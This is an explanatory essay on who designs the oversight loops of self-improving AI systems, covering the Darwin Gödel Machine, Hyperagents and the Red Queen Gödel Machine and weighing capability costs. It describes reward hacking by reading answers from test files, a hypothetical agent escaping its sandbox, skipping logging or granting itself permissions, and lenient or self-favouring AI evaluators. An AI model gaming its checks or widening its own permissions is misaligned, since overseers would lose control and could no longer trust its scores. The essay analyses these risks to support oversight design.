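# Who should design the oversight of self-improving AI, and what it costs in capability

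## What is an oversight loop, and which parts of it can AI design?

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to its own code, training or tools and keeps those that pass an evaluation. The oversight loop is the cycle of grading, checking, approving, rejecting and reversing those changes, along with the rules that govern it. People write most of these loops, but AI systems have begun to write parts of them. People disagree about how far this should go, because a loop written by people may limit what the system can do, while one the system writes for itself may not protect anyone.

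In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version is also better at producing the next one. Self-improvement need not be recursive, since a program could get better at translation every week without getting better at finding the next improvement.

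AI companies now use AI for much of the work of building AI, though still under human supervision. The Los Angeles Times, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, where "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt. OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

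Definitions of self-improving AI differ in how much human involvement they allow. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require the loop to run without continuous human supervision once someone has started it, but they allow separate programs to verify or score the model's work. A looser usage also includes systems where a person approves each change, but under either definition someone has to design the oversight.

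### One turn of the cycle

A coding agent is a language model inside a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. Suppose its owners give it 100 programming tasks, each with automatic tests, and it solves 40. They then let it change its own tools.

The agent reads the logs of its failed attempts. Its editing tool rewrites a whole file to change one line, which often breaks something elsewhere in the file. So the agent proposes a new tool that replaces only the relevant passage. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real coding agent that made much the same change to itself. The owners' software then starts a copy of the agent with the new tool and gives it the 100 tasks. The copy runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach other machines. The tests grade its work, and it solves 46 of the tasks.

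Next, a person or a trusted program examines the change itself to check that it touches only files the agent may edit, that the logs still record every command, and that the time limit still works. If it passes, the new version joins the store of kept versions and may become the parent of the next change. Otherwise, the owners discard it and go back to the old version.

The rise from 40 to 46 could be due to chance. If every task were an independent draw with a 40% chance of success, the score would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9 tasks, so an unchanged agent could easily score 46 on a second run. If 80 variants were no better than the original, the highest score among them would average about 52. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which narrows the spread, but the highest of many noisy scores still tends to overstate how good that variant is. This is one reason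 researchers keep a held-out test, a set of tasks excluded from the improvement process and used only to measure its result.

### Steering and checking

Grading and checking are separate jobs, even when one test suite has to do both. Grading directs the search towards more promising versions. It only has to be right on the whole, because a weak version that gets a lucky score just wastes some computing time over the next few rounds. Some designs deliberately keep low scorers because a later improvement may build on them.

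Checking ends in a decision to approve or reject one change. A mistaken approval can do lasting damage, because the approved version of the AI writes later changes.

Suppose the agent's next proposal raises the score from 46 to 60, but the new tool does this by finding the expected outputs in the test files and writing programs that return them. The agent is no better at programming. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. A held-out test would expose this, provided the agent could not read the new answers too.

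Suppose instead that the gain is real, but the new tool runs commands outside the sandbox with administrator rights and skips the logging because logging is slow. The agent does solve 60 tasks, and it would do about as well on held-out ones. A careful owner would still reject the change, and adding more programming tasks would not reveal the problem, because they measure only programming ability. A change can also pass every check without raising the score, for example if it only tidies the agent's code.

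An AI system that writes a better grader for programming tasks is helping to steer, while one that chooses which files it may edit is setting its own limits. Success with AI-written graders is therefore weak evidence about whether a system should control its own permissions.

### From proof to measured scores

In the earliest rigorous design for a fully self-rewriting system, a single proof did both jobs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer with a lifetime of T steps that receives a reward r(t) at each step t. Its goal, the utility u, is the reward it can expect over the rest of its life, given its own state and that of its environment:

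u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The software consists of a program that acts on the environment and a second program that searches for proofs. The designers also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and the utility, including how computing time reduces it. The proof searcher works through candidate rewrites until it can prove that making one of them now yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

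This rule accounts for better rewrites that the machine might find later. Their value is already included in the value of leaving the software as it is, because the machine would then keep searching. A rewrite that provably beats leaving the software unchanged is therefore worth making at once. Schmidhuber concludes that each such change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

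However, this guarantee has severe limits. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs it cannot find within its time and memory. The guarantee also covers only what the designers wrote into the utility function. If they omitted something that people care about, a rewrite that damages it may still come with a valid proof.

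Practical systems dropped the requirement to prove that a change will help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the line from Schmidhuber's machine, which was infeasible to build, to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each change on a benchmark instead. Zhang and colleagues argue that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to such an agent will help. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a coding agent a testing tool, may help in one setting and confuse the agent in another, depending on the tasks and on how the underlying language model was trained. It is much easier to try the tool and count the tasks solved than to prove in advance that it will help.

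This made self-improvement workable, but it also separated steering from checking. A proof of higher utility covers every situation the axioms describe, while a score of 46 covers only 100 tasks, so any further assurance has to come from elsewhere in the loop.

### The parts that someone must design

| Part | What the designer settles | A choice for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What the system practises on, and what stays held out | 100 programming tasks, and a separate held-out set |
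| Scoring rule | How an attempt becomes a score, and which evaluator assigns it | One point for each task whose tests all pass |
| Selection rule | Which versions survive, and which become parents | Keep a version only if it beats its parent by ten tasks |
| Permissions | What the system may read, edit and reach | It may edit its tools, but not the tests, the logs or the sandbox |
| Stopping and reversal rules | When a run must end, and how to undo a change | Stop after 80 versions or at any breach of the sandbox; store every old version |
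| Rule for changing the rules | Who may alter the other parts, and on what evidence | Two named engineers, between runs, with written reasons |

An AI system could in principle write any of these parts, but mistakes in some would do more harm than in others. A poor selection rule mostly wastes computing time, whereas loose permissions can let a faulty agent affect other machines. The rule for changing the rules deserves the most care, because whoever controls it can change all the others. For example, an agent that can't edit its own permissions but can decide who may edit them could give itself that right.

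### Four arrangements

The most cautious arrangement leaves all of these parts to people. The system may change how it works within fixed limits, and a fixed evaluator grades the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine is close to this. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) loosens the arrangement by making the meta agent, the part that edits the system's code, editable too, but the system still cannot change the evaluator or the task data.

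People can also let AI systems produce the evaluators while keeping control of the standard used to judge them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides its search for better agents and evaluators into periods. During each period, one fixed evaluator grades all the agents that depend on it, while the search generates challengers to that evaluator. At the end of the period, the software compares the evaluator and its challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of trusted labels or tests, and replaces the evaluator only if a challenger does better. After a replacement, it erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator so that the search never mixes grades from the old and new evaluators.

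The anchor for an evaluator of mathematical proofs consists of grades that human experts gave to Olympiad solutions, and the anchor for an evaluator of scientific papers consists of past decisions to accept or reject. People no longer write the evaluator, but they still set the test it has to pass. That test is weak because its labels are imperfect. An evaluator that matches past decisions on papers has learned what reviewers accepted, which is only roughly the same as what was good. Iacob and colleagues warn that supervision from a benchmark alone may limit how good evaluators can get. Their evaluators are also used for steering. They grade papers, proofs and code, and an anchor made of such grades doesn't test whether a change is safe to keep.

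A third possibility is to let the system edit everything. Schmidhuber's machine could edit all of its software, subject to the proof requirement. Among practical systems, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running and aims to search the entire space of possible agent designs. In discussing Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues point out that editing everything is an ideal, since every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, its execution environment or its objective. The practical question about a supposedly unrestricted system is therefore where its boundary lies and who can move it.

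Finally, an outside body, such as a regulator, an independent auditor, or an institution that several companies share, may set the rules or check them. This is compatible with any of the other arrangements, since an auditor could inspect a loop whether people or an AI system wrote it, but it changes who makes the final decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have made statements that point in this direction, though neither statement gives an outsider control over the company's oversight loop. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic has said that it would slow or pause development if its global competitors verifiably did the same, which would require someone to verify that they had. OpenAI, the newspaper reports, has said that whether and how to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

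### What supervision can cost

Capability cost is the performance, speed or range of use that developers give up when they choose one oversight design over a less restrictive one. Each of these three losses needs a different measurement.

Slower progress means reaching the same level later or at greater expense. To measure it, one would start two copies of the same system on the same tasks, one under each design, and record the budget b that each needs to reach a given held-out score s. The extra budget needed under the strict design is b_strict(s) − b_free(s). If the coding agent reaches 60 tasks in ten days when software approves its changes and in fourteen when a person does, human approval adds four days. The budget should include computing as well as time. Counting rounds of improvement can mislead, because a modified agent may call its language model far more often per round than its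 parent did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiments. Iacob and colleagues match their main runs by tokens, the units of text a language model processes.

A lower ceiling means that the stricter design never reaches the level of the freer one, whatever the budget. To measure the difference, both designs have to run until their scores stop rising, and the capability lost is the gap that remains on the held-out test. In practice a ceiling is hard to tell from very slow progress, since every experiment ends at some point. Iacob and colleagues report that search plateaued under a fixed evaluator but kept improving with co-evolved evaluators. This is the right kind of evidence for a ceiling, but both designs were ways of steering the search, and neither was a safety restriction.

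The remaining form is forgone uses, or work the system could do but its supervisors do not permit. Suppose the owners forbid network access, and 15 of the 100 tasks require a download. If they drop those 15 tasks from the benchmark, the agent's percentage score may not fall, which would hide the loss. Measuring this loss fairly would require fixing the list of wanted uses beforehand, counting how many each design allows the system to complete, and weighting them by value.

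All three measurements require a test that neither system could influence. Without one, reward hacking under the freer design would inflate its score, and the stricter design would appear to reduce capability more than it does. The stricter design may even increase capability, because a check that rejects a false improvement early keeps the search from using the rest of its budget on that version's descendants.

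## Does a hand-made improvement procedure limit a self-improving system?

Many self-improving systems contain a procedure that determines what to improve next, which people wrote and the system cannot change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues claim that these procedures fundamentally limit how fast a system can improve. They built a system that can rewrite its own improvement procedure and compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that can't. Jenny Zhang is the first author of the papers on both systems.

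If the claim is right, it may be an argument against human-designed oversight in general, depending on which hand-made parts the experiments changed.

### The regress argument

Suppose a base agent does the work and a fixed meta agent edits the base agent. The base agent can then improve only in ways that the meta agent's design allows. If the meta agent never reads error logs, for example, faults that show up only in the logs may survive however long the run lasts. Adding a third level to improve the meta agent doesn't solve the problem, because the third level is then fixed, as would be any level added above it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system has to be able to edit every level of itself, including the part that does the editing.

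*MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) suggests how the limit might work in practice. It hypothesizes that progress stalls when a system keeps diagnosing its failures in the same way and cannot revise its method.

The regress argument shows that any finite stack of supervisors has a fixed top level, but not that this level limits the system. A fixed procedure that can write any program could in principle arrive at any agent, given enough time. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) formalizes this point, showing that one fixed process can simulate a system that rewrites its own improvement rules if both have the same outside resources. Extra levels may still help by reaching a good agent sooner, but only experiments can settle whether they do.

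Self-editing can also make a system worse. *Dalek* (2026) describes an earlier program, the Self-Taught Optimizer, that improves other programs and then takes itself as input. Its average performance rose over successive rounds when it ran on GPT-4 but fell on weaker models.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with an archive that holds one simple coding agent, which has tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the software picks a parent agent from the archive, the parent makes a modified copy of itself, and the software tests the copy.

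To pick parents, the software gives each agent a weight:

w = s × h, where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent has solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5 if it has no such children and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves only 20% of its tasks and has no such children gets about 0.05. The software samples parents in proportion to these weights, so it mostly chooses strong agents with few such children, but weak agents still have some chance of being chosen.

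Next, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a task the parent failed. It reads the parent's code, the log of the failed task, and the benchmark's private tests for that task. It then proposes one improvement in the form of an issue report, which programmers use to request changes. The parent edits its own code to carry out the proposal. The child first attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest children go on to 200 tasks. The software keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

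Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Both scores are now out of date. *MetaShare* (2026) reports about 92% on a 60-task Polyglot subset with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

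The comparisons between versions of the system have held up better over time. When the original agent made all the edits, instead of improved agents editing their successors, the system still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. On the Polyglot subset used during the search, it reached 28%, against 38% for the full system. The version with a fixed editor thus achieved 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench and 14 points of its 24-point gain on Polyglot. Part of the difference may come from spending, since a SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 with the full system and about $10,000 with the fixed editor. But the fixed editor's gains tapered off early, which suggests that more money would not have closed the whole gap. Removing the archive lowered the scores much more, leaving the system at only 23.0% on SWE-bench and with no progress on Polyglot.

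### The hand-made step

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its tools and workflow, but not the diagnosis step. In that step, o1 follows a prompt written by people to look for a single improvement to general coding ability and to avoid problems such as endless loops and tools that work for only one project.

In coding, an agent can get better at improving itself despite this fixed step, because editing its own code is itself a coding task. Gains in other domains don't carry over in this way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of poetry, where learning to write better poems does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

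Even in coding, it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) cites an experiment by Melcer and colleagues on automatic prompt improvement, in which deliberately wrong labels worked about as well as correct ones. They attributed the gains to generic instructions and to keeping only the prompts that tested well. If the same held for agents that edit their own code, selecting tested variants would matter more than the diagnosis, and a hand-made diagnosis step would limit the system less. But the result may not carry over, because rewording a prompt is a much narrower job than redesigning an agent.

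### Making the improvement procedure editable

Hyperagents keeps the archive and removes the hand-made diagnosis. It puts the task agent, which does the work, and the meta agent into one program that the meta agent can modify. The initial meta agent gets the location of past results, the number of iterations left, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. Its descendants inherit any changes it makes to itself and use the changed version to make their own edits.

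During the runs, meta agents added several tools without being asked. They built records of scores across generations and a memory file of conclusions about which changes had helped. One added a check for lopsided answers. In one case of lopsided answers, the task agent had been accepting 99% of the research papers it reviewed and getting 49% of the decisions right. After a correction, its accuracy rose to 63%.

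Zhang and colleagues compared Hyperagents with several alternatives in two fields outside coding. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on a walking task, and in the held-out test they had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives the median test score over five runs of 100 iterations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

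| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the initial meta agent kept throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a diagnosis prompt that people rewrote for these fields | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
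| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

In coding, the editable system, Hyperagents, only matched the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine. Its median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (interval 0.231–0.280), while the Darwin Gödel Machine's score had risen from 0.142 to 0.307. This is still an achievement, since nobody had tailored Hyperagents to coding. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports an answer leak in the Polyglot set-up of both systems. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the leak, but its effect on the published scores is unknown.

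Outside coding, Hyperagents did significantly better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but that system's diagnosis prompt was about software patches. The comparison most relevant to the claim is with a version that also had a fixed, hand-made procedure, but whose prompt people had rewritten for the new fields. Hyperagents had the higher median in both fields, but neither difference was statistically significant.

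With five runs per method, this is weak evidence either way. If each run supplies one pair, an exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give a p-value no lower than 1/32, and only when all five pairs point in the same direction. The test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for Hyperagents. Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-customised version's rewards often taught it only to stand as tall as it could.

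The rise from zero in paper review overstates how much the agent improved at reviewing. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and an agent that accepted nearly every paper would get about half the decisions right. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to answer in the correct format. The version that kept its initial meta agent scored zero for a similar reason. In most runs, that meta agent, which had a one-sentence instruction, never fixed the format problem. This shows that a rudimentary fixed procedure does badly, which few people would dispute.

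### Does the system learn how to improve?

A better task agent alone could raise task scores. To test whether the meta agent had also improved, Zhang and colleagues moved agents from the paper-review and robotics runs to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The agent gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

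They measured this with a quantity called improvement@k. A meta agent produces up to k new task agents, starting from task agent A, and the researchers pick the best one by its score on a validation set:

improvement@k = test score of the best agent − test score of A

They set k to 50 and kept the meta agent fixed during the test. They then tested each half of the transferred program separately by removing the edits to either the task agent or the meta agent. Transferring both halves gave a median improvement of 0.630 (interval 0.540–0.630), and transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 (0.550–0.660). Transferring only the task agent gave 0.100 (0.0–0.560), and transferring neither gave 0.0 (0.0–0.130). Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the new field.

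This is the best evidence in the paper that the system learned something general about improving agents. It also complicates the claim about fixed procedures, because the successful meta agent was fixed for all 50 iterations. Systems that could keep editing their meta agents for 200 iterations ended at about the same level: 0.640 when they started from transferred agents and 0.610 when they started from scratch, a difference that was not significant. The quality of the procedure and its fit to the field seem to have mattered more than whether it could still change. But the system arrived at a good procedure by editing, and people had not supplied one for this field. The starting score was again zero because of a format problem, so some of the improvement may come only from a habit of checking past results.

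Zhang and colleagues also had a transferred meta agent work on ProofAutoGrader, an existing hand-made grader. The grader's accuracy on the full set of problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This smaller gain may better indicate how much the method adds where people have already done careful work.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which researchers should compare improvement methods by the updates they produce under equal budgets, and a claim of recursive gains needs evidence that successive inherited revisions improve later revisions. The transfer test matched the number of iterations but not the computing used in each. Each run also used only one inherited meta agent, so the test does not show that improvements keep building on one another.

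A system that is allowed to edit its own improvement procedure may not do so. On a combat task in *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), Hyperagents could modify its whole codebase, but none of the 80 changes it kept altered its improver, the meta agent. Some variants applied Hyperagents' improvement mechanisms to another agent program, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly allowed changes to the improver. In those variants, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the changes kept were to the improver.

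A simpler alternative to automatically redesigning an agent's surrounding code is to let the model do more work on each task. *Dalek* cites work by Wang and colleagues, who gave both approaches equal feedback and computing and found that the redesign did not consistently do better.

### What the system could and could not edit

Hyperagents made one important part of the self-improvement loop editable and left most of the others fixed.

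| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompts, tools, memory and workflow | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment |
| Evaluator and task data | Fixed | Fixed |
| Underlying language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of iterations | Fixed | Fixed |
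| Sandbox and time limits | Fixed | Fixed |

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the fixed parts of Hyperagents: safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable. In their side experiment, they made the parent-selection rule editable. The system first chose parents at random, and then the newest agent in the archive chose them using its own version of the rule.

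In every run, the agents soon wrote a version of the well-known upper confidence bound rule, which adds a bonus to the scores of options the search has rarely tried. Averaged over paper review and robot design, the editable rule reached a test score of 0.491 (interval 0.387–0.512). Random selection reached 0.428 (0.407–0.432), and the hand-made rule scored highest at 0.532 (0.384–0.586). None of these differences was significant. The editable version was also at a disadvantage because it had to start with random choices.

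The experiment gives no evidence that human design limited the system in this part of the loop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rules the agents wrote were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. People are also still improving hand-made rules. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, uses a new human-designed measure that scores a parent by how well its descendants do.

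### Does any of this count against safety checks?

These experiments test who should write the improvement procedure, which steers the search. People designed the evaluation in every version, and no comparison added or removed a safety check, so the results can't show that safety checks reduce capability. A system could rewrite its improvement procedure freely while people kept the power to reject any change, and the experiments don't show how that power would affect capability.

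Zhang and colleagues kept considerable control over their system. The agents' code ran in containers with limited time and memory and no general internet access. The agents could not see the test tasks, the software logged every prompt and code change, and people oversaw the experiments throughout. The researchers warn that such safeguards may become strained or unworkable as systems grow more capable, because a system may change itself faster than people can audit it. They also point out that an agent can still game the tasks it practises on even if the test tasks are hidden, and that a system trained to match human decisions can amplify the biases in those decisions.

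In the earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues suggested exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. Such a part is compatible with an editable improvement procedure. The regress argument supports letting a system change how it looks for improvements, but a part meant to stop the system can't do so if the system can modify it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence for the original claim. They used finite benchmarks and frozen commercial models, and they do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations even though the meta agent was free to change. They think the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible. The Red Queen Gödel Machine addresses this possibility by making evaluation "part of the improvement loop", as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026)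 puts it.

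## Does a fixed evaluator limit a self-improving system?

A self-improving system stops improving once its evaluator can no longer tell a better version from a worse one. In a plain-language account of their work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues compare such a system to a student who studies for one exam. If the exam is easy, the student soon gets full marks and has nothing left to aim for. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* argues more generally that every self-improvement loop uses some signal in place of human judgment and can get no better than that signal.

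A fixed evaluator can limit a system in other ways. Some tasks, such as writing an original research paper, have no automatic test. For other tasks, the tests are so slow or uninformative that each one does little to guide the search.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is designed to replace the evaluator during the search while preserving a way to judge what counts as better. It is named after biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

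### How the evaluator changes

The method is clearest in paper writing. The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace contains a writer, a reviewer and a meta agent that can edit all of the workspace's code, including its own. In each period, or epoch, one frozen reviewer grades the papers of every writer in the archive, while the meta agents' edits produce challengers to that reviewer.

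The software tests the challengers on an anchor set of 100 human-reviewed papers, half accepted and half rejected. The method uses these past decisions to produce a judge for new papers, which have no known correct decision.

When the epoch ends, the software compares the challengers with the current reviewer. It scores each one by the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S is the number of correct decisions and F is the number of wrong ones. This is a cautious estimate of the reviewer's true accuracy, and the software uses it instead of raw accuracy because a challenger that has judged only a few papers may have been lucky. For example, if the current reviewer got 80 of 100 papers right, its estimate is about 0.73. A challenger that got 9 of 10 right has higher raw accuracy, but its estimate is only about 0.64, so the current reviewer stays. It also stays if there is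 a tie.

If a challenger wins, the software deletes the old reviewer's scores but keeps the agents and their papers. It grades an old writer again only if the search returns to that writer. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control run, replacing the reviewer hardly changed the ranking of agents (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above), so the new reviewer had little influence on the search.

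Regrading old work after replacing the reviewer takes many evaluations, so the software allows replacements only at checkpoints, each twice as far into the run as the one before. This keeps total regrading to at most twice the number of evaluations in the run. If the software could replace the reviewer after every evaluation, regrading could grow with the square of the run's length.

Meta agents see results only from a training set. Results on a separate validation set, which includes the anchor, determine which agents and evaluators survive. The final measurements use a held-out test set.

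### How far the standard can slip

Let Q be the share of the anchor that an evaluator would get right if the software scored it on every item. In practice the software has only estimates of Q. If every estimate is within η of the true value, then after a replacement

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The challenger won because its estimated score was higher. At worst, the software overestimated the challenger by η and underestimated the old evaluator by η, so the challenger's true score can be at most 2η below the old evaluator's.

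Suppose η is 0.02 and the current evaluator is right on 80% of the anchor. The software might estimate its accuracy at 78%. A challenger that is right on just over 76% could get an estimate of just over 78% and replace it. One replacement can therefore lose at most 4 percentage points. But the bound compares each evaluator only with the one before it, so the losses can add up. Five such replacements could lower the standard from 80% to just over 60% without breaking the bound.

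This would take bad luck every time, with errors close to the maximum and in the wrong direction. Scoring every candidate on the whole anchor rules it out, because Q then rises at every replacement. Iacob and colleagues' proof for this case also implies that an anchor of N equally weighted items allows at most N replacements, since each one gains at least one item.

However, both results concern only accuracy on the anchor. The agents' work may become quite different from the anchor's examples, and an evaluator could then become more accurate on the anchor while getting worse at judging that work.

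### Results against a fixed evaluator

When the evaluator changes during a run, a rising score may mean that the agent has improved or that the evaluator has become more lenient. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends comparing successive versions of a system under one fixed reference, and rescoring saved versions with different evaluators to detect drift. Measuring the benefit of a changing evaluator therefore requires a fixed one, and Iacob and colleagues used held-out tasks and fixed panels of judges for this purpose.

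The baseline combines the editable code of Hyperagents with the search rule of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well. Its evaluator never changes.

| Field | Held-out test | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 28 tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot (programming exercises) | 166 tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Robot reward design | 30 trials, six from each of five runs | 0.306 (standard deviation 0.128) | 0.365 (standard deviation 0.053) |
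| Paper writing, share accepted | 100 papers, four AI reviewers | 21.8% (95% interval ±4.0) | 38.8% (95% interval ±4.8) |
| Proof writing, mean mark out of 7 | 20 problems, three AI graders | 3.73 (standard error 0.43) | 4.33 (standard error 0.41) |

These figures come from a single run of each system, except in reward design. The intervals reflect the limited number of test items, but nobody knows how much the results would vary if the whole search ran again.

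The coding gains are small. On DeepSWE, the percentages correspond to 23 tasks for the Red Queen Gödel Machine and 21 for the baseline. The paper gives no intervals, but standard 95% intervals would run from about 64% to 92% and from about 57% to 87%, respectively. A paired test would be more sensitive because both coders attempted the same tasks, but with a net gain of two tasks, an exact paired test can't give a p-value below 0.5. On Polyglot, the totals are 119 and 116 tasks, and the p-value can't be below 0.25.

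These comparisons don't rule out a real benefit. The DeepSWE coder also did better at higher reasoning effort, by two tasks at medium and one at high. On Polyglot, the search needed between 1.35 and 1.72 times fewer tokens than the baseline. But the coding evidence alone would give little reason to think that a fixed evaluator had been limiting the system.

The reward design experiment is better evidence because it has five runs per system, but the researchers changed the practice tasks on a preset schedule and did not test an evolving AI evaluator. The simulated robot first learned to walk on open ground, then with an obstacle in its way, and then with a wider one. Agents that practised on this schedule wrote better rewards for the held-out jumping task. All five runs produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five when the tasks stayed the same. This supports changing the tasks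 a system practises on, with people deciding how to change them.

### What the AI judges add to the result

The gain was largest in paper writing. With about the same amount of search, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 38.8%, and a much longer search raised it to 40.5%. One of the four judges was a reviewer that the Red Queen Gödel Machine had produced, and it might have favoured the machine's own writers. But without that judge, the rate still rose from about 26% to 42%.

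The judges disagreed widely about the same papers. The most lenient accepted 64% of the baseline's papers and 81% of the new system's. The strictest, a reviewer prompt from the company Sakana AI, accepted 1% and 2%. The average therefore depends heavily on which judges the researchers include. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the 400 verdicts as independent when each paper received four.

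All four judges were AI systems, and no human reviewer read the papers. Iacob and colleagues cite research in which AI agents fooled AI reviewers with unsound papers. The experiment cannot show whether the new writers learned to do better research or to write what AI reviewers tend to accept.

The result for proofs is weaker. In the comparison where the two searches used the most similar number of tokens, the system's prover scored 3.73, the same as the baseline. The prover that scored 4.33 in the table took about four times as many tokens to find as the baseline's best. Iacob and colleagues report that the baseline had stopped improving by then, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the higher score.

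They also compared these provers with a static one, a hand-built pipeline that achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The static prover scored 4.07 and the evolved prover scored higher, but one of the three graders had evolved alongside the evolved prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the static one 4.08.

The static prover also earned full credit more often than the evolved prover, on 55.0% of gradings against 48.3%. The evolved grader again gave its partner, the evolved prover, the highest marks, awarding full credit to 60% of its proofs, while the other two graders did so for 40% and 45%. Without the evolved grader's scores, the evolved prover still beats the fixed-evaluator baseline (4.03 against 3.60), but the gap is only about as large as the standard error of either score. Iacob and colleagues call the wins on proofs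 narrow in their plain-language account.

### Did better evaluators cause the gains?

The best evidence that a fixed evaluator can limit improvement comes from a further set of runs on paper writing, with a cheaper model. When the reviewer never changed, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers. Its scores could then no longer guide the search, because every new writer would get the same perfect score. When the software could replace the reviewer, the writer kept facing new standards, and reviewer accuracy on the anchor reached 91%, versus 78% in the run without replacement.

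Similar runs on proofs support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The full system's prover scored 3.60 (95% interval 2.55–4.67), and the prover from a run without replacements scored 2.64 (1.74–3.55), so the intervals overlap. In another version, the grader could evolve but never took over the grading. It matched human marks on 65.7% of proofs, compared with 67.3% for the full system's grader. So the graders improved about as much when they didn't affect the search, presumably because both versions had human marks to train against.

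The evaluator's contribution is hardest to see in coding. The baseline judged coders by the benchmark's tests, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine added an AI code reviewer to those tests. Iacob and colleagues did not run a version with a fixed code reviewer, so the gain, if it is real, could come from having a second evaluator rather than from improving it.

Their own records suggest that the reviewer's verdicts did little to produce the best DeepSWE coder. The software replaced the code reviewer 11 times in that run. Until the last replacement, the reviewers it promoted accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The search produced its best coder after only three replacements, when one of these lenient reviewers was in place. Later verdicts could at most have helped the software recognise that coder's quality.

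Another explanation is that the coder benefited from sharing code with a reviewer. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted changes affected code that both roles used, or changed both roles at once. The first change in the winning line let the reviewer read the repository before judging a patch and also rewrote the coder's instructions. Work on one role may have produced ideas that helped the other, even though the reviewer's verdicts were poor.

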